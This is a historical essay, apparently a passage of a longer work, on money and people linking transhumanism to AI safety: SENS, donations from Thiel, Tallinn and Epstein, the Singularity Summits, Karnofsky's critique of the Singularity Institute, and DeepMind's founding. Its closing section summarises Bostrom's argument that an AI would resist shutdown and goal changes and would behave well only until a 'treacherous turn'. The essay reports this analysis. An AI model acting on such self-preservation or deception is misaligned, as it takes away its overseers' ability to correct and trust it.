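In 2006 nine scientists who study ageing published a paper called "Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan" through *MIT Technology Review*. One of them, Heidi Tissenbaum of the University of Massachusetts Medical School, later told *Smithsonian Magazine* that de Grey was brilliant but had no experience in the field. She said the group was alarmed that he claimed to know how to prevent ageing "based on ideas, not on rigorous scientific experimental results".

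The magazine had offered $20,000 to any biologist who could show that SENS was too wrong to deserve serious debate. Its judges decided that nobody, including the nine gerontologists, had done so. The decision gave de Grey only limited support, because the critics had to meet a very high standard and a plan can be worth debating without being likely to work.

Judy Campisi, a biochemist at the Buck Institute for Research on Aging in California, raised a more specific problem. A cell can pick up mutations each time it divides, and some mutations lead to cancer. She thought damaged cells had evolved to stop dividing as a protection against cancer. The protection only had to last about 40 years, because few of our ancestors lived longer. In later life the same cells contribute to inflammation, and so to cancer and other diseases. Removing them might prevent a lot of illness, but nobody was sure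 what the side effects would be.

De Grey's approach might get around this problem, because if doctors cleared out senescent cells every few years, the body could still produce new ones when it needed to stop a tumour. That is a reason to run the experiment, but the experiment is still needed to find out whether it works. Campisi herself collaborated with his organisation and served on its advisory board, though she put the upper limit of human life at around 115 to 120 years.

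Tissenbaum had lengthened the lives of roundworms and mice, and found that the animals were sluggish and frail in the extra time. She and her colleagues warned that the same result in people would probably make health care unaffordable. Her finding counts most strongly against treatments that delay death without removing the causes of frailty. De Grey wanted to remove those causes, and said his purpose was to relieve suffering from chronic disease. It frustrated him that interviewers kept asking about a world full of thousand-year-olds, though his own prediction that people would live that long had encouraged the question.

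Campisi said that de Grey had "two hats", one for raising funds and another for talking to scientists, and that when he wore the second he didn't really believe anyone would live to 1,000. But de Grey told the same reporter that someone who would live that long had "absolutely" been born.

By about 2017 Tissenbaum had become much friendlier. She credited de Grey with bringing attention and money to the field, and said that his foundation was now doing basic research "like any other lab". Companies had also taken up parts of the programme. Unity Biotechnology, backed by Amazon's Jeff Bezos, was testing ways to remove senescent cells in animals. Biologists could no longer dismiss SENS as one man's list of ideas, though neither development shows that all the repairs together would stop ageing.

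De Grey also spent a lot of time with technology workers. Fight Aging!'s *Immortality 2.0* quotes an account of a lunchtime talk to 50 Yahoo employees, in which he said that many people in the room had a good chance of living to 1,000. He often spoke at Google too. Google later set up Calico, a company that studies ageing, but his talks there are weak evidence that he played any part in this.

### Thiel and Tallinn at the Singularity Institute

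Thiel's first recorded support for the Singularity Institute was also an offer to match other people's donations, up to $100,000, from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. Timelines reports that supporters reached the limit, so the institute raised about $200,000 in two months. It had raised about $9,000 in two months of 2004. Thiel joined its board of advisers on 13 February 2006, and he and his foundation remained important donors until 2015. He also became an early investor in the AI company DeepMind.

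A matching offer helps the donor as well as the charity, because it shows how much other people are willing to give. If nobody else had given to the institute, Thiel would have paid nothing. Other people put up $100,000 too, though his offer may not have caused all of their giving, since some of them would presumably have donated that winter anyway.

The institute broadened its plans once it had more money. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research. Goertzel, who had once written a critical essay about the Extropians, wanted to build artificial general intelligence. In 2008 a grant from the institute helped him start OpenCog, an open-source project to build it, and Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for 11 interns to work on the project. Google and the institute thus both funded OpenCog, but Google's programme supported many open-source projects, so its funding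 is weak evidence of the company's view of superintelligence.

The institute did not yet manage its money well. In November 2009 an intern discovered an embezzlement, and the institute reported $118,803 in theft for that year, more than Thiel had matched in donations in the winter of 2005.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, began giving soon afterwards. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, he and Edwin Evans, the largest donor listed in the institute's 2004 bulletin, offered to match donations up to $125,000. The following spring and summer, Tallinn exchanged messages about the institute's work with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. Tallinn's apparent willingness to discuss his reasons with Karnofsky, a sceptic, suggests that his interest was serious.

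### Jeffrey Epstein's gifts

Jeffrey Epstein was a financier who sought out famous scientists and funded some of their work. He pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to charges of soliciting prostitution, one involving a minor. Federal prosecutors charged him with sex trafficking in 2019, and he died in jail that August. In January 2026 the Justice Department released a large part of its files on him, including his correspondence with Goertzel.

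In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, written after the release, Goertzel listed gifts totalling about $360,000 to his projects between 2001 and 2016. He reconstructed most of the list from the released emails. He wrote that about $100,000 came after Epstein's sentencing in 2008 and the rest before it. But the gifts he lists come to $100,000 in 2001 and about $260,000 from 2009 onwards, so he may have swapped the two figures.

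The 2001 gift paid for a one-year research fellowship at the University of New Mexico. Later gifts were smaller, but some brought in much more money from elsewhere. The Hong Kong government's research grants required matching private funds. Mycroft, in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, found that Epstein committed at least $113,000 towards OpenCog. This helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million (about US$1.14 million) in public money for the project, about ten times what Epstein committed.

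Press reports are probably wrong about at least one of the gifts. The Beachcomber's *Islander bankrolled by Epstein on and off for nearly two decades* (2026) reported that Epstein's foundation gave $100,000 to Humanity+, where Goertzel was vice chairman. An earlier Miami Herald article cited Goertzel's résumé for a $100,000 gift that paid his salary, almost certainly the New Mexico fellowship. The Herald also reported a 2011 gift of $20,000 to the World Transhumanist Association, by then called Humanity+. Goertzel lists only $10,000 through Humanity+ that year. The other $10,000 may have gone to something besides his work, or one of the figures may be wrong.

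Many of the emails are requests, which don't show that Epstein gave anything. In *funding sought for Human-Level AI Roadmapping workshop at U. Tennessee Knoxville* (2009), sent that June, Goertzel asked Epstein to help pay for a workshop on the steps towards human-level AI. Goertzel's list doesn't include the workshop. That August, he told Epstein what writing he could finish if somebody funded his time that autumn, and his list does include about $50,000 for six months' work on a book. In October, he suggested in *I'm in New York thru Tuesday with Cassio* (2009) that they meet while he was in the city for the Singularity Institute's conference, but that email alone shows only that he wanted a meeting.

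The institute, now called MIRI, says it received $50,000 from Epstein in 2009 on behalf of OpenCog. It was lending OpenCog its charitable status so that donors could deduct their gifts from tax, and it says nobody on the staff noticed Epstein's name. The donation is probably the $50,000 that Goertzel remembers as money for the book. He also lists $2,000 to the institute for a videographer.

Epstein approached MIRI again in October 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky emailed him that month, explaining MIRI's research and saying it had raised $257,000 of the $750,000 it needed from its autumn fundraiser. MIRI's staff later said that Epstein offered $300,000, about three fifths of the shortfall, and that they looked into him and turned him down. Epstein made no gift, but someone could fairly object that his conviction was public by then and that they should not have discussed money with him at all.

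Epstein Wiki's *Ben Goertzel*, a page by volunteers who study the files, describes two other large sums. Epstein's accountant said that a $300,000 gift proposed in 2014 did not go ahead. In 2016 Epstein approved $150,000 for Humanity+ in connection with another researcher's visa and salary. The table below leaves out both because an approval, though stronger evidence than a request, isn't a record of payment.

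Epstein wanted publicity for his giving and sometimes sought it before he had given the money. In August 2014 someone working for his foundation was drafting an article about iCog Labs, an AI laboratory in Ethiopia. Goertzel replied that the foundation had not funded it. His list includes $25,000 for a laboratory in Ethiopia that year, so the money may have come after the article.

According to Goertzel, who received the money and is our only source on Epstein's influence, Epstein never tried to control the research. He did make suggestions, such as giving AI systems IQ tests. Goertzel designed a scheme for this, but nobody funded it.

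In 2015, when the allegations against Epstein were back in the news, Goertzel wrote to him that they were either made up or involved mature people who had consented. Epstein approved $25,000 for Goertzel the same day, according to The Beachcomber. Goertzel now says that he believed Epstein's false account of the case, should have checked it and deeply regrets taking the money. Mycroft reports that no evidence connects Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

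### The gifts side by side

| Date | Giver | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Epstein | University of New Mexico, for Goertzel's fellowship | $100,000 | Goertzel |
| 2005–06 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $100,000, matching others | Timelines |
| 2006 | Thiel | Methuselah Foundation | $500,000 pledged, plus up to $3 million in matching | Fight Aging! |
| 2006 | Three members of the Three Hundred | Methuselah Foundation | $300,000 pledged | Fight Aging! |
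| 2009 | Epstein | Goertzel's book and an AI conference | About $60,000 | Goertzel |
| 2009 | Epstein | Singularity Institute, for a videographer | $2,000 | Goertzel |
| 2010–11 | Tallinn and Evans | Singularity Institute | Up to $125,000, matching others | Timelines |
| 2011 | Epstein | Humanity+ | $10,000 or $20,000 | Goertzel; Miami Herald |
| 2013–16 | Epstein | Goertzel's later projects, partly through Humanity+ | $188,000 | Goertzel |
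| By 2017 | De Grey | SENS research | $13 million | Smithsonian Magazine |

The amounts mix money paid with money only promised, so a grand total would mean little. Even counting Thiel's whole pledge as paid, de Grey's $13 million is about three times everything else in the table combined. The table leaves out Thiel's later gifts to the Singularity Institute and most of the small donors, whose gifts determined how much Thiel, Tallinn and Evans had to pay.

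### Palantir and defence money

Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which makes software for finding connections in large datasets. The CIA's venture fund, In-Q-Tel, was an early investor, and Palantir sold its software to intelligence and defence agencies. Palantir is probably the best-known link between a patron of transhumanist causes and the military.

Thiel is a clear case of a shared person, and a more important one than the invented engineer in section one, because he had real influence over both Palantir and the groups he funded. He could have introduced people or asked for favours. To show that he did, we would need something like a contract between Palantir and one of the groups, or a letter in which he asked de Grey or Yudkowsky to work on a military problem.

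In-Q-Tel's investment in Palantir is poor evidence by itself that the CIA paid for Thiel's gifts. A venture fund buys shares in a company, and the company normally spends the money on staff and equipment. A founder can give that money away only if some of it reaches him personally, for instance by selling his own shares. Thiel was already rich from PayPal when he offered the institute $100,000, so he did not need Palantir's money.

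Thiel gave personal and philosophical reasons for funding research on ageing. He told a reporter in 2015 that he had always felt death was terrible and that he preferred to fight it. The Star Tribune quotes him saying that we should try to escape evolution or "transcend it in our society". His interest in better software for intelligence agencies may have been unrelated to these views.

An intelligence agency did pay one person at a group Thiel supported. Goertzel told Epstein in the August 2009 message that he had been paid early that year to write a report for IARPA, which funds research for America's intelligence agencies, and that he was turning it into a book on how machines could reason about time and space. He was then the Singularity Institute's research director, but he also ran two companies, and he described the payment as his own rather than the institute's. IARPA could have wanted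 the report without being interested in the Singularity. A machine that reasons about time and space could help an analyst work out from thousands of messages who was where, and when.

Military research also overlapped with the science of ageing. The issue of Fight Aging! that announced Thiel's pledge also included a report on a strain of mouse that could heal a severed spinal cord. DARPA had asked for grant applications on regeneration, and scientists around the country were studying these mice together. Regrowing tissue in wounded soldiers might require some of the same methods as renewing it in old people, which was de Grey's goal. His supporters could use whatever the scientists published.

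## 2006 to 2013: the Singularity Summits and the separation of AI safety from transhumanism

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had argued for combining longer lives, molecular machines and superintelligence, and Kurzweil had covered some of the same ground in his 1999 bestseller, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) brought the combination to a wider public. In it, Kurzweil described "three overlapping revolutions" in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, by which he mostly meant artificial intelligence in the case of robotics. Bill Joy had feared the same three technologies. Kurzweil expected new medicine to keep people alive until tiny robots could repair their bodies from the inside and connect their brains to machines.

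Kurzweil's book was in its fourth printing after two months, according to the host who introduced him in the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*. A few years later, KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, found that the paperback was selling about as well on Amazon as *The Great Gatsby*.

Kurzweil got most of his predicted dates by extending exponential curves. He liked to point out that thirty ordinary steps take you to 30, but thirty doublings take you to a billion. The journalist Carl Zimmer heard him make this case in New York in October 2009, during an outbreak of swine flu. In *Can You Live Forever?*, Zimmer objected that scientific understanding does not grow as fast as computing power. Scientists had sequenced 4,087 complete flu genomes by then, but New Yorkers could do little except wash their hands and wait for a vaccine.

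Kurzweil's earlier forecasts fit this objection. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1998, and one beat the champion in 1997. In 1999 he predicted that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009, but they did not. His record is a reason to take his dates for AI more seriously than his dates for the end of ageing.

In the book's part on warfare, Kurzweil writes that he was one of five members of the Army Science Advisory Group, which advised the US Army on research priorities. His résumé of about 2004 did not mention this role. He also thanks John Parmentola for checking what he wrote about military technology, and Max More and Ralph Merkle for checking other subjects. He was therefore a shared person in the sense of section one.

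### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute helped turn interest in Kurzweil's book into a yearly conference. The first Singularity Summit was a free one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Yudkowsky (2006) announced it on the Extropians' mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* and warned that seats were filling quickly. A Stanford teaching programme hosted the summit, and the co-sponsors included the institute, Peter Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and a transhumanist student group.

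Kurzweil gave the keynote, Drexler spoke about molecular manufacturing, and Max More asked whether wisdom would keep up with intelligence. The organisers also invited critics, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who wanted people to stay as they are. He appeared from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image. Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, also spoke. He had led the team that won DARPA's $2 million prize for a driverless car, but the contest was open, so his talk is weak evidence of what the agency thought of the Singularity.

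A comment under *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), an announcement by someone at the institute, puts the cost of the Stanford event at $110,000. The institute and its sponsors paid all of it. For the 2007 Summit, at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, the institute charged $50. Reason (2007) estimated the audience at 600, while *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007), by one of the speakers, put it at about 1,000. Ticket sales raised $50,000, or 1,000 tickets, so the higher figure is probably closer unless many ticket buyers did not attend.

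The institute considered the early Summits successful with the press but not as fundraisers. In 2008 Thiel and other donors agreed to give $2 for every dollar spent on tickets. When the Summit moved to New York in 2009, a weekend ticket cost $498 and more than 800 people came, according to Myers (2009) in *Machine Intelligence*. At full price, 800 tickets would have brought in almost $400,000, but students and early buyers got discounts.

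### Who spoke

The table below sorts the speakers at the 2007 and 2009 Summits by the main affiliation the organisers gave them. The 2007 column uses the 17 names in a news release (Emerson, 2007, in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*) and adds Kurzweil and the investor Steve Jurvetson, whose talks MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists. The 2009 column uses the programme in *Singularity Summit 2009*, a collection edited by Andy Ross.

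| Main affiliation | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 9 | 4 |
| University or research institute | 2 | 14 |
| Movement group | 4 | 4 |
| Defence or defence contractor | 0 | 0 |
| Other, such as writers and foundations | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 26 |

In 2007 the largest group of speakers came from business, including Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, and an engineer from IBM. In 2009 just over half of the speakers were academics. The speakers that year included a philosopher of mind, several neuroscientists and a chemist who built structures out of DNA. The organisers still wanted executives to come. The Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit* (2009) promised that participants could "network with strategic business leaders", and Thiel joined a panel on venture capital, which the table leaves out.

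At least three of the 2007 speakers had some connection to defence, though none came from a defence agency or a company that mainly sold weapons. Kurzweil had advised the Army, and Thiel had co-founded Palantir. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had co-founded iRobot, which sold vacuum cleaners to consumers and bomb-disposal robots to the military. None of the three men's talk titles in MIRI's list mentions military work. Thiel's, for example, was about financial markets.

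The "movement" row also counts people by job rather than belief, so Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, both transhumanists, appear under universities. Ben Goertzel moved from "movement" to "business" because the organisers listed a different one of his jobs.

An observer from The New Atlantis, whose editors had mocked the converging-technologies report, expected grand statements at the 2009 summit but mostly heard "dry talks, PowerPoint slides". But Thiel asked the audience to vote on which of seven scenarios worried them most. The options included killer robots, engineered disease, a nuclear war between Israel and Iran, and the Singularity taking too long to arrive.

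### Singularity University

Kurzweil also helped start Singularity University with Peter Diamandis, a space entrepreneur who ran the X Prize Foundation. Diamandis said the idea came from Kurzweil's book (Pae, 2009, *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*). Despite its name, the school sold short courses. A nine-week summer course cost $25,000, and a three-day course for executives cost $12,000. Subjects included AI, nanotechnology, human enhancement, law and finance.

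Google was the school's first "corporate founder", according to SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus*, and a venture capital firm, ePlanet Ventures, soon joined it. Google's co-founder Larry Page later spoke at the school. Google's sponsorship is better evidence of business support than a Google employee's talk at a Summit. But the founders presented the school as a way to tackle poverty, hunger and pandemics, so a company could sponsor it without believing in radical life extension.

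The school opened in June 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, whose director was Pete Worden. According to his U.S. Air Force biography, *Brigadier General Simon P. Worden*, he worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, throughout the 1980s. He retired from the Air Force in 2004 after 29 years and then advised DARPA on space. He was also a governor of the National Space Society, which the L5 Society had merged into. Like several members of the Citizens' Advisory Council in 1981, he had ties to both missile defence and the space activists.

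NASA (2009) at first called Worden one of the university's founders, then published a clarification. He had hosted the founders' conference in September 2008, and he and his colleagues had contributed ideas, but no NASA employee ran the university or had a financial interest in it. The university's agreement with NASA was a lease on NASA property, which is quite different from a military grant. Worden is another influential person connected to both groups, but by then he worked for a civilian agency.

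### Dale Carrico's charge

Ties like these worried Dale Carrico, a left-wing critic who counted some transhumanists among his friends. In October 2007, he attacked the movement on his blog Amor Mundi after reading a report of the World Transhumanist Association's conference in Chicago. Marvin Minsky had said at the conference that scientists "shouldn't have ethical responsibility for their inventions". Kurzweil had told the audience that he didn't recall anybody voting on whether there would be an internet.

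Carrico argued that many transhumanists expect progress to arrive by itself and create so much wealth that people will no longer need to fight over who gets what. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask who pays for research or who will own the results, so those decisions stay with the companies and armed forces that already make them, whatever the transhumanist intended. For this reason he thought transhumanist ideas suited "corporate-militarist interests", though he did not claim that the Pentagon secretly ran the movement. He predicted that rich backers would support its more reactionary members, while left-wingers such as James Hughes made it look respectable.

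A co-founder of the Immortality Institute, a life extension group, replied in the comments that an atomic bomb explodes whether or not people's belief in it helps generals. This is a good answer to the claim that bad politics can make a technology impossible, but Carrico was mainly writing about the politics. The co-founder also said that transhumanist groups lived on many small donations. This was not true of the Singularity Institute, since Thiel had provided half of the $200,000 it raised in the winter of 2005–06.

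Another commenter, Anne Corwin, thought Carrico was mistaking awkwardness for elitism. She wrote that many transhumanists had grown up with nobody to talk to about robots and physics, and were glad to have found one another. She saw life extension as properly working health care for old people.

Hughes doesn't seem to have answered Carrico's post directly, but he had a political programme that addressed much of it. In *Citizen Cyborg* he had already argued for regulating enhancements and helping everyone afford them. He calls this position "technoprogressivism", and described it to Gizmodo (2022) as a "social democratic vision of an enhanced future". Under it, voters would make the decisions Carrico cared about. Left-wingers could at least argue for this programme if they stayed in the movement, and their leaving would have made the movement more libertarian.

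Part of Carrico's prediction came true. Hughes himself wrote in 2012 that libertarians and believers in the Singularity had campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board and push out the left. The Summits and Singularity University also fit what Carrico said about business, but they fit what he said about the military much less well, since no defence organisation sent a speaker to either Summit in the table. He could answer that an idea can be useful to the armed forces even if they have no contact with the people who hold it. Testing that would require an example of transhumanist ideas changing a decision about military research, and Carrico did not offer one.

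### Bostrom's institute and Yudkowsky's blog

While the Summits were promoting the whole combination of transhumanist ideas, a few people were building a case for AI safety (the work of preventing AI from causing great harm) that did not depend on the other ideas.

Oxford University opened Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, as part of a school funded by James Martin, who had become rich as an author and consultant on computing. Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006) lists Bostrom as the institute's director. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, but much of his work at Oxford was on *existential risks*, dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. People can want to prevent these even if they don't want to extend their own lives.

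Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute, told Gizmodo that the transhumanist groups had mattered mainly as "intellectual salons", where people found problems they later worked on professionally. He gave Bostrom's work on existential risk as an example. The older interests continued at Oxford. At the 2009 Summit, Sandberg presented a plan for copying a human brain into a computer, and he thought this was only about 20 years away.

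Yudkowsky drew people in by writing about a different subject, how to reason well. He published a long series of essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog Robin Hanson started in November 2006. The essays explained, for example, how far a piece of evidence should change your mind, and why a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less likely. In February 2009 he used the essays to start a new site, LessWrong.

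A LessWrong reader could learn all this without caring about cryonics, and would then come across the argument about AI. According to Timelines, the Singularity Institute called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". Several of the institute's larger donors first heard of it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. Drexler had taken a similar approach in the 1980s, talking to people about computers and spacecraft before he mentioned freezing the dead. But LessWrong's readers also learned there to look for mistakes, including the institute's.

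In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how quickly an AI could pull ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve itself so fast that it would soon be more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small inventions that companies would buy, sell and copy, so no project would get very far ahead. If Hanson was right, the goals of the first superintelligence would matter much less, because many others would be competing with it.

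By the summer of 2009, some people on LessWrong already saw themselves as a separate group. *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* (2009) named Hanson and two philosophers as speakers "of note to rationalists" and put Kurzweil, de Grey, Goertzel and even Thiel, the institute's most famous donor, among "the usual suspects".

Elsewhere, people were still promoting AI and life extension together. In November 2009 Kurzweil spoke by video to open a meeting of longevity researchers and investors in Manhattan Beach, California. According to Metro Silicon Valley's *The Methuselah Manifesto*, he said that in about 15 years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. This had not happened by 2024. Peter Voss, who ran the AI company where Shane Legg had worked, offered to supply thousands of artificial researchers to work on ageing. In 2007 Voss had thought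 human-level AI would quite likely take less than five years, and in 2009 he said it would take six.

### Holden Karnofsky's critique

The institute needed to persuade people like Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He took the danger of AI seriously, and had written on the GiveWell blog that it was a shame so many people laughed it off. But he did not think the institute was a good place to donate, and explained why in a long LessWrong post in May 2012 (Karnofsky, 2012).

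He first asked readers to suppose that the institute had designed a superintelligence to be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. He argued that the programmers might have written down the wrong values, or the machine might have a false picture of the world, and that nobody could test the theory before betting everything on it.

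This objection is weaker than it looks. If a careless design were certain to kill everyone, a 10 per cent chance of success would still save, on average, 700 million of the seven billion people then alive. The objection is much stronger if there is a safer way to build the machine, and Karnofsky thought there was.

Karnofsky distinguished *tools* from *agents*. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but the driver decides what to do next. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky argued that almost all software worked as a tool, and that a superintelligence could too. People could read its plans and ignore the bad ones, and could even ask it how to build a safe agent. He thought the Singularity Institute was making things more dangerous by encouraging people to work on agents.

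But a driver can check a route because it is short and made of familiar roads. A plan for curing ageing might have a hundred thousand steps, and nobody could work out all its side effects. The tool would have to pick out the ones people cared about, which brings back much of the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve.

Some people told Karnofsky that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless would not stop to use a theory of Friendliness. He overlooked a more ordinary reason to build agents, which is to save their users work. A careful company might build one for that reason, and it would want the theory.

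His other complaints were about the organisation. He saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to such a difficult task, and thought that giving it more money at that point would probably do more harm than good. He also rejected the argument, common among its supporters, that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation, and said the institute's own leaders seemed to reject it too.

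Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, read a draft of Karnofsky's post. He replied that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. A comment under the post listed the improvements since September 2011 and described the institute as "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both later published longer responses.

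The critique, which advised against funding the institute, became the most upvoted post in LessWrong's history up to then, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*. Yudkowsky had set up the site partly to find supporters for the institute.

### The sale of the Summit and the new name

The institute held its last Summit in October 2012, and in November it ran a week-long workshop on logic and probability, the first of a series. On 6 December, Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Summit. Timelines quotes a supporter, Joshua Fox, who thought the conference had always been "off-topic" for the institute and suited the university better. On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That April it said it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. By August the university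 owned the web address singularity.org.

The Summit's programmes had been moving away from some of the older themes for years. Drexler's 2006 talk is the only one in MIRI's list with molecular manufacturing in its title. Speakers discussed regenerating tissue in 2010 and living past 100 in 2011, but no talk in 2012 had ageing in its title. That year's speakers included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, neither of whom was known for advocating life extension. Uploading was still a topic in 2012, when Hanson spoke about a society of copied minds.

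Karnofsky's critique probably didn't start the change, since Muehlhauser had begun reforming the institute the year before. But it showed what the institute could gain by separating from transhumanism, because Karnofsky was willing to discuss AI risk at length and his objections had nothing to do with cryonics or nanotechnology. A mathematician could now work on a problem about self-modifying programs without seeming to endorse Kurzweil's diet book, and donors were less likely to confuse the institute with Singularity University, which charged executives $12,000 for a three-day course. But the institute gave up a large yearly audience. Singularity University didn't continue the Summit in its old form, and some of its character carried over to the conferences of effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money and time. Amy Willey Labenz, who had produced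 the last three Summits, later organised some of these conferences.

The institute had never listed life extension as a purpose on its tax forms, so it had less to remove from them than its change of name suggests. From 2010 to 2012, its stated purposes were to develop safe self-improving AI and to improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology. In 2013, its stated purpose became to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". The methods it listed included building such a machine itself if necessary, with "humane, stable goals".

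The institute's leaders also still expected an intelligence explosion. Two days after announcing its new name, the institute published Muehlhauser's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. Some leaders still held the older transhumanist hopes too. At the 2010 Summit, Yudkowsky gave a talk on "simplified humanism", his name for the view that saving the life of a 120-year-old is good for the same reason that saving a child's life is good.

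## 2010 to 2021: from the Singularity Summits to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The 2010 Singularity Summit took place in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August. The speakers included Yudkowsky, who spoke about simplified humanism, and Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist from London. According to a profile on the website of SPE, an engineers' society, Hassabis began to say what he wanted to build, stalled, and then finished the sentence with "AGI". AGI, or *artificial general intelligence*, is a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person.

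By that autumn Hassabis was running DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. All three companies had ties to people from the Summits. DeepMind got its first large investment through them, OpenAI's founders mostly took ideas from them, and Anthropic was connected to them largely through effective altruism.

### DeepMind's first investor

Legg had the longest history in these circles. He had worked at Peter Voss's company a2i2 and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His 2008 doctoral thesis was titled *Machine Super Intelligence*. Legg has said he formed his forecast for AGI after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2011 he told an interviewer that there was a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050.

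In the same interview Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered germ a close second. He put the chance that humans would die out within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. He told TIME that at DeepMind he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

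Legg also knew where to look for money. He took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, according to a *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and had himself ranked second in the world among players under 14. Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to invest £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million.

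As noted in section one, a conference talk usually proves little. This conference led to a payment within months, though the introduction probably mattered more than the talk.

An investment shows less about a person's beliefs than a gift of the same size, because investors hope to get their money back. According to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few others would have. By late 2012 he had stopped, because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Thiel was evidently thinking at least partly as an investor, since someone who cared only about reaching superintelligence, or about making it safe, would not have minded DeepMind becoming mainstream.

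Jaan Tallinn has said that his fund invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds but not its first, correcting the common description of him as an original backer alongside Thiel. The fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. If it still held that share when Google bought DeepMind, the stake was worth about $6.5 million.

Hassabis also met Elon Musk through Thiel's fund, at one of its conferences about two years later. The two then had lunch at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not considered this risk, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to its work.

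Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014, after Google co-founder Larry Page had watched a DeepMind program play Atari games it had taught itself. DeepMind's founders had insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. The founders' choice of Google is better evidence that they were concerned about these risks than anything they said in public talks, though they may also have preferred Google for its computers and researchers. The oversight board first met in August 2015, more than a year after the sale.

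### What Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Readers of the Extropians' list or of Yudkowsky's essays already knew much of the argument, but now an Oxford professor was making it in a book from a university press.

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom thought that one project's AI might improve itself so quickly that the future would depend on that AI's goals. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*, so a superintelligence could devote itself to making as many paperclips as possible.

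Some intermediate aims help with nearly any final goal. Even if nobody builds malice into it, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal and to take metal and energy that people need.

Tests might not reveal the problem. A machine that is still weak and knows people are watching has a good reason to behave well, whatever its goals. It would misbehave only once nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn" and concluded that people needed to solve the control problem before building such a machine, since they might not get a second attempt.

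A reader could accept the claims about goals and still reject the conclusion. If progress is gradual and many companies share it, as Robin Hanson expected, no single machine's goals will determine the future. A program that only answers questions, like Holden Karnofsky's "tool", may have no lasting goal to protect. Bostrom considered both possibilities and thought neither was safe enough to rely on.

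The book still covers the older transhumanist hopes, but Bostrom now discusses faster copies of human brains, genetic enhancement and links between brains and computers as possible routes to superintelligence. He says little about whether they are desirable. Molecular manufacturing appears mainly as something a superintelligence could invent and use against us.

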